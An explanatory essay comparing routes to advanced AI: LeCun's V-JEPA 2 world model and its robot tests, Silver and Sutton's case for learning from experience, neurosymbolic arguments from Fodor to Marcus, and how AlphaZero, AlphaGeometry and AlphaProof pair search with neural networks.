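The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, as in training. The planner samples 800 random actions, scores each one, keeps the best, and samples 800 more near them. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the resulting action, takes a new picture and plans again.

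This planner is ordinary hand-written code, so if we classify systems by what controls them, LeCun's robot is a program that calls a network, even though he is betting on deep learning. Sutton's bitter lesson does not count against the planner, because its code contains no facts about cups or gravity.

Planning with representations also saves a lot of computation. Assran and colleagues compared their model, V-JEPA 2-AC, with Cosmos, a model that generates video, on the same graphics chip. V-JEPA 2-AC made 8,000 predictions in 16 seconds. Cosmos took four minutes to make 800, which is about 150 times slower per prediction. With Cosmos, picking up one object and putting it somewhere else would take over an hour.

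### The robot tests

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Octo had already been trained on more than a million recordings, and the team trained it further on the full collection of robot videos that included V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours. The table shows average success rates across the two laboratories, with ten attempts per task in each laboratory.

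| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Cosmos, which the team tested in one laboratory only, never managed to pick up and place either object.

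These are good results for a model trained on so little robot data, with no training on the tasks themselves and no reward. But each figure comes from only 20 attempts, and some are hard to reconcile. V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed a box more than twice as often as it grasped one, although placing a box requires grasping it, so details of the set-up evidently matter a lot.

People also did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks they supplied three photographs in order, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that in longer plans, prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With 100 options at each step, there are 10,000 two-step plans and ten billion five-step plans. The team also moved the camera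 by hand until they found a position that worked, because the model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move.

The encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The robot is still far clumsier than a four-year-old, so a shortage of video is evidently not the main problem. A child sees in much finer detail and, more importantly, chooses where to look and what to touch. The closest equivalent in V-JEPA 2's training is only 62 hours of data from a robot that people controlled.

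Larger versions of V-JEPA 2 did better, as believers in scaling would expect. Assran and colleagues raised average accuracy on six recognition tests from 84.2% to 88.2% by combining about eleven times as many videos, a larger encoder, longer training, and longer, higher-resolution clips. In a test of predicting what a cook will do one second later, the right action was among the model's top five guesses 32.7% of the time with 300 million weights and 38.0% with a billion. An earlier system based on a language model with eight billion weights had reached 27.6%. The largest V-JEPA 2 encoder has about one seventieth as many weights as Chinchilla, and nobody can tell from results at this size whether scaling the method further would produce the abstract reasoning that superintelligence would need.

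### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta to pursue this programme at a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). The company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. It says it will build systems that understand the real world, remember, reason and plan, and that are "controllable and safe". It wants to work with manufacturers, hospitals and robot makers, and eventually to offer a "universal world model". LeCun has given no date for the first such model, according to The News.

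LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, a French report on the launch, pointed out that AMI had neither a product nor a research result of its own. The closest it had to a research result was VL-JEPA, which LeCun and several engineers who later joined the company published in December 2025. VL-JEPA answers questions about images and video using representations, which it turns into words only when necessary. With 1.6 billion weights, it reportedly matched the best comparable models of about two billion while using 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. This is a gain in efficiency, but it provides little evidence about how to reach human-level AI.

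Little had changed by September 2026. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story, quotes AMI's head of world models, Michael Rabbat, as saying the company was in a "research and building phase". He would not discuss its products. For now, the public case for LeCun's approach rests mainly on work he and his colleagues did at Meta.

### The era of experience

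V-JEPA 2 learns mostly by watching, whereas Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents to learn mostly by doing. They argue that imitation can bring a system to a competent human level in many fields, but probably not far beyond it. Good human data are running out, and existing text does not contain theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover. Human judgement also limits what a system can learn, because if an expert decides which answers deserve a reward, the system cannot learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate.

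Unlike a chatbot, the agent they propose has one continuous stream of experience that may last for years, so it can pursue distant goals and adapt as it goes. It acts on the world directly, through software or laboratory equipment, and not only by talking to a user. It also learns from grounded rewards, which are measurements of what its actions caused. A health assistant, for example, might receive a reward based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity over several months, so nobody would have to judge in advance whether its advice sounded sensible.

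A single measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant. Silver and Sutton suggest that a second neural network could combine many measurements into one reward based on what the user wants, and adjust how it combines them according to the user's satisfaction. Like LeCun, they also expect the agent to build a world model and plan with it. LeCun's model learns mostly from observation, while theirs is continually corrected against the results of the agent's actions.

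"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, illustrates the danger of relying on human thought with examples from history. A system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by making predictions and testing them. A system that only imitated people would have kept reasoning as they did when it was trained.

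The best evidence for learning from experience comes from games and mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Outside mathematics, though, results take longer. An agent that tried one health plan a day would need about 270,000 years to make 100 million attempts. A million copies that pooled what they learned could do it in 100 days, but this would require a million willing patients.

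Sutton has a partial answer to slow rewards, a method called temporal-difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward it can expect from its current situation. After each step it calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, r is any reward received on the way, and γ is a number, at most one, that discounts later rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, then captures a piece and raises the estimate to 0.7. With no reward yet and γ = 1, the error is +0.2, so the program reinforces the capture without waiting for the game to end. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton applied this idea to a founder who spends ten years building a company and can tell along the way whether success is becoming more likely. The method works only as well as its estimates, which start out as guesses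 in a new field.

Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents of this kind never moved from simulations to open-ended problems in the real world. They think current technology, with the right algorithms, is powerful enough to make that possible.

### Why Sutton calls language models a dead end

Sutton goes further in the interview, which Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, published in 2025. He says a world model should predict what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. In his view it also has no real goal, because predicting the next token changes nothing in the world. Without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say, so the model has nothing against which to check its knowledge. And if a conversation takes an unexpected turn, its weights stay the same, so it learns nothing from the surprise. (Whether networks could keep learning after release is a large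 subject in itself.)

Sutton takes animals as his model. A squirrel learns about its world without teachers or examples of correct behaviour, and he thinks understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He calls language "a small veneer on the surface". Patel objected that no squirrel has made a semiconductor. People can make them because they copy skills that earlier generations built up, and much of that knowledge is in writing. Sutton accepted that culture works this way, but still considers it a small addition to trial and error.

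Sutton's claim about prediction is too strong. Much text reports what happened, and knowing about glass helps a network predict the end of a sentence such as "she dropped the glass on the stone floor and it". If the network guesses wrong during training, training adjusts it toward the real next word. His point about surprise holds up better, because that correction stops once training ends.

Both men now have companies. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with a former student. The lab eventually aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and uses only 20 watts. Sutton credits language models with about a quarter of intelligence, a more favorable view than "dead end" suggests. In BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, he also calls current deep learning methods "weak and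 inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines his proposal, in which every component learns continually and each weight has its own learning rate, which the system also learns.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to build a "superlearner". He describes his aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). The superlearner is modeled on AlphaZero, which learned without studying human games. By April 2026, the company had raised $1.1 billion without a commercial product (Exame, *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA*, 2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Adshead, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin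 GPU power*, 2026). These announcements show that investors take the idea seriously, but they are not evidence that it works outside games.

### World models inside language models

Researchers can check directly whether a network that learns from sequences of symbols builds a model of what the symbols describe. They use a probe, a small program trained to read some fact from the network's internal numbers. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Probes could recover what was on each square with an error rate below 2%. When the researchers altered the internal numbers to represent a different position, the network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using its model of the board to choose moves. Gurnee and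 Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that simple probes could also estimate the locations of cities and the dates of events from the internal numbers of ordinary language models.

Such models can be badly wrong in places even when the network predicts very well. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on taxi routes through New York. It gave valid directions nearly all the time. But when they reconstructed the street map implied by its answers, they found streets that do not exist and would be physically impossible. Its directions also got much worse when they forced it to take detours.

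These experiments refute the claim that imitation can never produce a world model, but they do not show how good such a model can get. A list of Othello moves fully determines the position, while written descriptions of a kitchen leave out nearly all of its physics.

### Adding reward, images and robots

Language models also no longer learn from text alone. Developers now reward them for correct proofs and working programs, which gives them something close to the goals and ground truth that Sutton asks for. Silver and Sutton write that the shift to experience may already have begun in language models. Patel raised this with Sutton and suggested that imitation gives a model the starting point for learning from experience.

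Simple arithmetic supports Patel. A network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have one chance in 10^100 of producing a particular 20-token answer, so it would never earn a first reward. Pretraining raises the odds enough for trial and error to begin. AlphaZero did not need pretraining, because even a game between two random players often produces a winner. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge is never bad in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get locked into it. He also regards mathematics as a special case, because working out the consequences of assumptions is different from finding out how the world behaves. That objection is harder to apply to an agent that runs a program and learns from the result, although a computer is a much more orderly environment than a hospital.

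Systems that combine text with images and video blur the division further. Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model, and the combined system scored 84.0% on a test of questions about videos, the best result at the time for a system with about eight billion weights. *Atlas* (2026), from World Labs, another start-up, presents a model trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D scenes together. Unlike a JEPA, Atlas generates the images themselves, up to a minute of sharp video at a time, so the difficulty of predicting pixels has not stopped that approach. World Labs says performance still improves with more compute, and offers Atlas as a way to turn video of real places into simulations for robots.

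Robots ought to provide the clearest test of LeCun's view, and they have attracted money and researchers. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) opens with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who, after nearly eight years of work on language models, began to feel that he was getting nowhere. But simulations, start-ups and a robot arm that grasps a box a quarter of the time are not evidence of general skill. Clumsy robots would also not prove that language models are a dead end, because much of the work that a superintelligence would have to do, including most AI research, takes place on a computer. LeCun's argument also depends on the claim that a system cannot reason well about abstract matters until it understands physical ones, which the robot tests do not address.

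## The case for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning

LeCun, Sutton and Silver want to change what a network learns from, but advocates of hybrid systems doubt that this is enough. They think ordinary networks can't reliably combine familiar parts in new ways, and that a symbolic procedure should do the combining. The argument is older than deep learning and began as a dispute about the human mind.

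### Systematic thought

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that neural networks do not explain it. A tourist with a phrase book may know how to say one sentence but not its reverse, whereas a native speaker can say both.

In a symbolic system, the thought that John loves Mary is a structure such as LOVES(John, Mary), with a relation and two slots. A system that can build it has everything it needs to build LOVES(Mary, John). In a network, one unit might respond to "John loves Mary" and another to "Mary loves John", and training could produce either unit without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network can as easily be unsystematic as systematic, so the fact that people are always systematic needs some other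 explanation.

A network could also implement a symbolic system, as the transistors in a computer do. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argues in *Systematicity redux* that networks fail as a theory of the mind if they cannot explain systematic thought, but that if they explain it by implementing a symbolic "language of thought", they are not an alternative to one.

The dilemma matters less for AI. If gradient descent produced a network that reasoned with symbols, its developers would not care whether it counted as mere implementation. The argument counts against scaled networks only if training fails to make them systematic, and experiments have to settle whether it does.

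### Copying binary numbers

Marcus made the argument testable. In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998), he argued that people extend general rules to any item, while the popular networks of the time could not extend them beyond the kind of examples they had trained on. The simplest such rule is identity, f(x) = x, which Marcus (2003) compares to a computer's copy operation. Since x can hold anything, the rule works for numbers nobody has tried before.

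Suppose a network has one input and one output for each digit of a five-digit binary number, and learns to copy even numbers such as 00010 and 01100, which always end in 0. If it then receives the odd number 00111, it answers 00110. Lecture slides from UC Irvine give a four-digit version, in which people answer 1111 and the network answers 1110.

The mistake follows from the way gradient descent works. In the simplest network of this kind, the last output depends on a sum:

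z = b + w · x₅ + (terms for the other four digits)

x₅ is the last input digit, w is its weight and b is a learned constant. The output is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to 0 when z is very negative. The gradient for w is the error multiplied by x₅. Since x₅ is 0 in every training example, this gradient is always zero, and w keeps its random starting value, say 0.1. The correct last output digit is also always 0 in training, so training pushes b down, perhaps to −5, and makes the other input digits irrelevant. For an odd number, x₅ is 1, so z is −5 + 0.1 = −4.9 and the output is below 1%. Extra layers do not help, because the weights leading out of the last input still never change.

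The network has not made a logical error, because "copy every digit" and "copy four digits, then write 0" fit the training data equally well. But it learns to copy each of the five digits separately, so training on the first four does not help it copy the fifth. Marcus concludes from this that the network lacks a variable.

Sharing weights would also solve the problem. If all five positions use the same weight, as in convolution, training on the first four digits sets the weight for the last one too. Transformers apply the same weights at every position in a text, so the original example does not directly apply to them. Marcus could fairly reply that shared weights are a small piece of built-in symbol manipulation. In his 1998 paper, he acknowledged that such an architecture might avoid the problem.

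A related difficulty arises with symbols that never occur in training. Say a network learns that two-letter words such as AA and KK are good and AK is bad, but never sees Y or Z. People would rate YY above YZ. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) proves that a broad class of learners cannot do this. If every letter has its own input unit, swapping Y and Z in the second position leaves the training data unchanged but turns YY into YZ. A learning method unaffected by such swaps must therefore give both words the same rating, at least on average over its random starting weights. In the paper's experiments, networks partly generalised when letters shared input units. The proof therefore rules out certain combinations of encoding and training method, not neural networks in general.

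Marcus also drew on evidence from infants. In 1999 he and his colleagues reported that seven-month-olds who had listened to patterns such as "ga ti ga" could tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe", although all the syllables were new. McClelland and Plaut replied that the results were not evidence for abstract rules, because statistical learning could account for them. An infant could notice that a sound repeats without representing a variable. The experiment does show that people generalise this way very early and from little data.

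### The current argument for hybrids

Belle and Marcus say that purely neural models struggle with structured reasoning, need a lot of data, do not easily absorb expert knowledge, are hard to explain, offer no guarantees and do badly when conditions change. Their core argument is still about variables. If Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cy, then Ana is taller than Cy, whatever the names are. Language models may do well on familiar problems and fail on slight variations, so Belle and Marcus call a separate logical solver "unavoidable".

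Belle and Marcus claim more than their evidence supports. That evidence includes a planning study from 2022 and two studies from 2025, one by Apple on puzzles and one by Salesforce on business tasks. A failed test shows that a particular model lacks a skill. To show that no network could acquire it, they would need an impossibility proof that covers modern networks and how developers train them.

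In Logic-LM, a language model translates a problem into logical formulas and a symbolic program derives the answer. This has the clear advantage that the answer is certain to follow from the formulas, but the formulas may not match the meaning of the question. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), first published in Nature, describes a test in which GPT-3 translated a question about touching a blue object on a certain date. Its formulas looked right at first, but they had the date touching the object. GPT-3 is an old model, but any design that translates first and reasons afterwards has this weak point. In *Beyond Large Language Models*, Belle similarly concedes that AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, DeepMind's hybrids for olympiad mathematics, work in a field with well-defined rules and verifiable solutions, and that less formal problems are harder.

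The computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI: towards sound reasoning and causal learning and the road to AGI*, wants to connect the two parts more closely. He proposes a cycle:

1. Train a network a little.
2. Extract rules from it, for instance by using its answers to build a decision tree.
3. Reason with the rules, and let experts check or correct them.
4. Build the corrected rules back into a smaller network, and train again.

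In his example, one network learns from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller, and another learns which of two handwritten digits is larger. Both relations obey the rule that held for Ana, Ben and Cy, with "greater" in place of "taller". Once the system has extracted this rule, it can apply the rule to towers of any height and use what it learned from blocks to help with digits.

The rule extends this far only because a person or procedure has specified that it has no exceptions. Over a few football matches, "beats" looks much like "greater than", but a team can lose to one it would expect to beat. Logic guarantees that conclusions follow from the rules, but not that the rules are true, and d'Avila Garcez accepts that data may require the system to revise them. The rules may also describe the network badly. He calls how well they match it "fidelity", and he thinks a large language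 model may be too large to extract knowledge from. His proposal therefore works best on networks much smaller than the ones it is meant to replace.

There is better evidence that hybrids need less training data. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, combined a neural network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that answers questions such as "is the rubber object behind the green object?". She told Nature that a neural network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her hybrid needed a tenth as many. With only 7,000 examples, the hybrid reached 92%. But the scenes were simple, and people knew in advance which relations mattered. Nobody would know that for the unsolved problems a superintelligence would work on, and Mao hopes for systems that invent their own symbols.

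### Intuition and program search

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, puts less weight on expert knowledge. He defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, so a system that needs a million examples of each new task is not very intelligent, however well it performs. He thinks deep learning supplies something like intuition, a quick sense of what looks promising, while reasoning is more like writing a program, because it combines discrete operations into an exact procedure. He wants networks to propose the operations and a search algorithm to combine them.

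Suppose a puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the task is to find the transformation that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. With a library of 100 operations, such as "rotate" or "fill the enclosed area", there are 100⁶, or a trillion, possible six-step programs. If a neural network narrows the choice to five operations at each step, only 5⁶ = 15,625 remain. The system can run them all and keep those that reproduce the three examples exactly. It can do this for a puzzle unlike any it has seen, provided the library contains the necessary operations.

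The network has to be accurate, though. If its five suggestions include the right operation 90% of the time, they will include it at all six steps in only 53% of cases (0.9⁶). The library is also a problem. If people write it, the system depends on what they thought to include, and if the system extends it, something has to recognise which new operations are worth keeping. Still, the search itself is a simple loop, so the bitter lesson is hardly an objection to it.

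### Structure inside a list of numbers

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered Fodor and Pylyshyn by showing that a network's numbers can represent structure without a separate unit for each thought. His method, the tensor product, gives one list of numbers to each role and another to each thing that can fill it. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the lover's role be (0.6, 0.8) and the beloved's (0.8, −0.6). To put John in the lover's role, the network multiplies each of John's numbers by each of the role's, which gives a two-by-two grid. It does the same for Mary as the beloved and adds the grids:

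| | First role number | Second role number |
|---|---|---|
| First filler number | 0.6 + 2.4 = 3 | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 |
| Second filler number | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 |

No single cell stands for John, but the network can recover his list by multiplying each row by the lover's role: 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. "Mary loves John" uses the same lists with the roles swapped and gives a different grid. A network that can represent one sentence this way can therefore represent the other.

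*Systematicity*, a study that compared people with simulated networks, supports Smolensky's approach. In it, two widely used kinds of network generalised less than people did, but tensor networks overcame this limitation. Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the representation of John is not really a part of the grid, and so cannot cause anything in the way a stored symbol can. This matters little to engineers if the network gives the right answers. The bigger limitation for them is that Smolensky chose the roles and the multiplication himself, so his method proves that numbers can carry structure but not that ordinary training will find it.

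### Training a network to recombine

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that networks trained in the ordinary way on "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" usually could not carry out "jump twice". In 2023, they reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that a standard transformer could learn to recombine words if it was trained on tasks that required this.

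They first tested 25 people on an invented language. Each person saw 14 phrases with their meanings, which were rows of coloured circles, and then interpreted ten new phrases. For example, if "lug" means a blue circle and "fep" means "three times", then "lug fep" means three blue circles. Other words reversed the order of their neighbours or put one around the other. People gave the answer the rules required 80.7% of the time.

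The transformer trained on a long series of small languages, and words such as "dax" changed meaning from one language to the next. Memorising the meanings was therefore useless. To reduce its loss, the network had to work them out from the examples it was given and combine them. It was right 82.4% of the time on the test that people had taken, and its mistakes were similar to theirs.

The result disproves the claim that a network must contain a symbolic reasoner to generalise like this. It also weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's premise a little, since people broke the rules in about a fifth of their answers. But Lake and Baroni had included typical human errors in the practice material, so the network's similar mistakes are not surprising. They also wrote the program that generated the languages. On other benchmarks, the network failed every item that required longer outputs or more complex sentences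 than it had practised.

Language models have since had far more varied practice. Their training data include code, mathematics and many texts that define a term and then use it. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) review later research and conclude that transformers can learn to combine parts systematically, but rarely do so by default. Success depends on how they are trained and whether the data cover enough combinations, and variety can matter more than scale. They propose using symbolic resources, such as graphs of medical facts, to generate exercises for small specialist models. Much of the benefit of the symbols would then come during training, as it did for Lake and Baroni.

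### Whether running code makes a system a hybrid

In 2023 OpenAI gave its models a code interpreter, which let them write Python programs, run them and read the results. Python has real variables, and a one-line program copies odd numbers as easily as even ones. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus sees this as a victory, arguing that developers built in the ability to manipulate symbols because networks had not learned it. He quotes Chollet, who considers it obvious that a language model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic.

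Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), extends the claim to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Leaked source code included a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which he likens to classical symbolic AI. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. The number of branch points cannot establish this. A better test would run the same harness with a weaker model, and the same model with a much simpler harness, to see which change reduces performance more.

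Defenders of scaling can answer that the plan still comes from the trained weights, because the model learned when to call the interpreter and what code to write. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet also relies on symbolic software, but few people would conclude that the accountant's brain needs a logic engine.

Researchers who favour hybrids disagree about the boundary too. As *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes, all the processing in Kautz's type 1 is neural, so it would include even a plain language model. D'Avila Garcez rejects that, but he does count an agent whose model writes code that then runs. The choice of definition changes the verdict on several larger claims:

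| Claim | If running code makes a system a hybrid | If people must have written the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The leading coding agents are hybrids | True | Mostly false, because the model plans the work |
| Recent progress supports scaling | Only partly, because tools produced some of the gains | Largely true, because models learned to use the tools |
| A superintelligent language model that used Python would vindicate Marcus | True | False |
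| The bitter lesson counts against hybrids | Hardly, because Python contains no expert knowledge | True if the reasoning encodes expert knowledge |

The broad definition makes the case for hybrids very hard to refute, since almost any capable AI would use a computer. It does highlight the important fact that exact tools help. Marcus points to xAI's Grok 4 launch results, in which tools raised the model's score on a difficult exam far more than extra training did. Those tools included internet search as well as Python, so the improvement did not all come from symbolic reasoning.

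Under the narrow definition, the dispute is about the future. Marcus expects trustworthy AI to need more explicit knowledge, reasoning and world models than today's agents have. Sutton told Nature that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Developers will have to write more of the reasoning themselves as they take on harder problems if Marcus is right, but will be able to delete much of what they have already written if Sutton is.

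## How a program that calls a neural network works

Marcus and Sutton disagree about how much of the reasoning people will have to write themselves. Google DeepMind has built four programs in which people wrote part of it: AlphaZero for board games, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof for olympiad mathematics, and AlphaEvolve for designing algorithms. In all four, ordinary code decides when to call a neural network and what to do with its output.

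### AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and a value for the position between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The weights start out random, so these numbers are useless at first, and AlphaZero improves them by searching. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the search method, Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations.

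Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program adds the value to the running average of every move on the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves. At each step on the way down, the program picks the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

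Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total number of visits to all the moves available in that position, and a larger constant c makes the search explore more widely. With c = 1, a choice between two moves might look like this:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability, P | 0.7 | 0.3 |
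| Visits so far, n | 30 | 6 |
| Average value, Q | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Exploration term | 0.7 × 6/31 = 0.14 | 0.3 × 6/7 = 0.26 |
| Score | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Move A has the better average, but the program tries move B because it has hardly explored B. If this simulation ends in a position worth −0.6, B's average falls to zero and its score to about 0.23, so the program returns to A in the next simulation.

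In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move. If 680 of them chose A and 120 chose B, the program stores 0.85 and 0.15 as training targets, and picks its actual move at random in those proportions. These targets are usually better than the network's first guess of 0.7 and 0.3, because they reflect what the search found further down the tree. When the game ends, the program also stores the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Gradient descent then reduces this loss:

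loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the network's value for the position, p is its move probabilities and π is the stored proportions. A small extra term discourages large weights. If the program won the game and v was 0.2, the first part is 0.64. The second part is 0.48, and would fall to its minimum of 0.42 if the network's probabilities matched the stored proportions. After enough training, the network immediately produces roughly the result that used to take 800 simulations, and a new search can improve on it. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours this way, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games.

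The search also makes the program less sensitive to the network's mistakes. A conventional chess program scores a move by the position it leads to if both sides play their best replies, so one badly wrong evaluation can decide the move. AlphaZero averages evaluations over many positions, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and lost none of their 100 games.

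People gave AlphaZero the rules of each game, which it needs to generate legal positions and score finished games. They also matched the network's inputs and outputs to the shape of the board, but gave it no opening moves or piece values. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, began by learning from databases of human games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first to show that a game program could be both general and strong. Only the method is general, though, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go.

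### AlphaGeometry

In AlphaGeometry, a symbolic program does most of the reasoning. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system pairs this program, a deduction engine, with a small language model. The engine applies if-then rules about geometry and uses algebra to work out angles, ratios and distances. It repeats these steps until it proves the theorem or finds no new facts.

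For example, suppose the task is to prove that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, the angles at B and C are also equal. The engine finds no proof using only these three points, so the program calls the network, which writes "construct D as the midpoint of BC". The engine then derives that BD equals DC. Triangles ABD and ACD therefore have three pairs of equal sides, which makes them the same shape, so the angles at B and C are equal.

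On harder problems, the two parts take turns until they find a proof or reach a limit. The engine reasons only about points already in the diagram, and it cannot try every possible new point because there are infinitely many, so the network chooses which to add. Earlier programs chose new points with hand-written templates, but AlphaGeometry's network learned to choose them. The program considers up to 512 of the network's most promising constructions at once.

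Few human proofs in geometry exist in a form that a computer can read, so Trinh and colleagues made their own training data:

1. A program generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, each describing a diagram.
2. The deduction engine derived everything it could from each set.
3. For each derived fact, the program traced the proof backwards to find the steps and premises it depended on.
4. If the proof used points that the statement of the theorem did not need, the program moved those points out of the premises and into the proof.

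The last step turns a finished diagram into a training example for constructing the extra points a proof needs. Suppose a diagram contains a triangle ABC, the point H where the altitudes from B and C cross, and the points D and E where those altitudes meet the opposite sides. The engine uses D and E to prove that AH is perpendicular to BC. The theorem mentions only A, B, C and H, so the training example leaves D and E out of the problem statement, and the network has to learn to add them.

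After removing duplicates, the team had over 100 million theorems with proofs, and about 9% of the proofs needed an added point. They trained the network on all the proofs, then again on that 9%. This required no human proofs, but people had written the deduction rules and the list of constructions used to generate the random diagrams.

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems alone and 25 with the network's help. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, found that the symbolic part took 63.8% of the running time and the network took 36.2%. Because the engine is so specialised, it handles only some of plane geometry. Even after setting aside combinatorial problems, Trinh and colleagues could express only 75% of recent olympiad geometry problems in its language.

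### AlphaProof

AlphaProof works in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. A proof in Lean starts from a goal and changes it through commands called tactics. Suppose the goal is to prove that for any n there is a prime number larger than n. A useful first tactic defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. The remaining goals are to show that p is prime and that p is larger than n. The second is true because dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1. When the proof is complete, a part of Lean called the kernel verifies it.

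In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat proving a theorem as a single-player game. The position is the current list of known facts and goals, and the moves are tactics. A network with three billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. A tree search much like AlphaZero's uses both outputs.

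AlphaProof's search differs from the one used for chess in two ways. First, a tactic is a piece of text, so the program cannot list every possible move. It samples tactics from the network instead, and samples more of them along the most important paths. Second, some tactics split one goal into several, and the program must prove them all. AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, which favours short proofs, and judges a split by its longest branch. If one goal needs three more tactics and the other needs eight, the position is worth −8.

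AlphaProof's network first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate the tactics in around 300,000 steps of human proofs in Lean. The next stage was reinforcement learning, which required far more problems than people had ever written in Lean. A chess program can start every game from the same position, but a program that practised on only one mathematical problem would not learn much mathematics.

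The team therefore used another language model to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean, in many versions, which gave around 80 million formal statements. Many translations did not match the original problem, but that did little harm in training because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement. It chose at random which to attempt. Lean checked each attempt, and training on the successful ones improved both the suggested tactics and the estimates of difficulty. This stage took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

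As in AlphaZero, training moved some of the work of search into the network. The final version could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, while early versions could not solve that many even with far more search.

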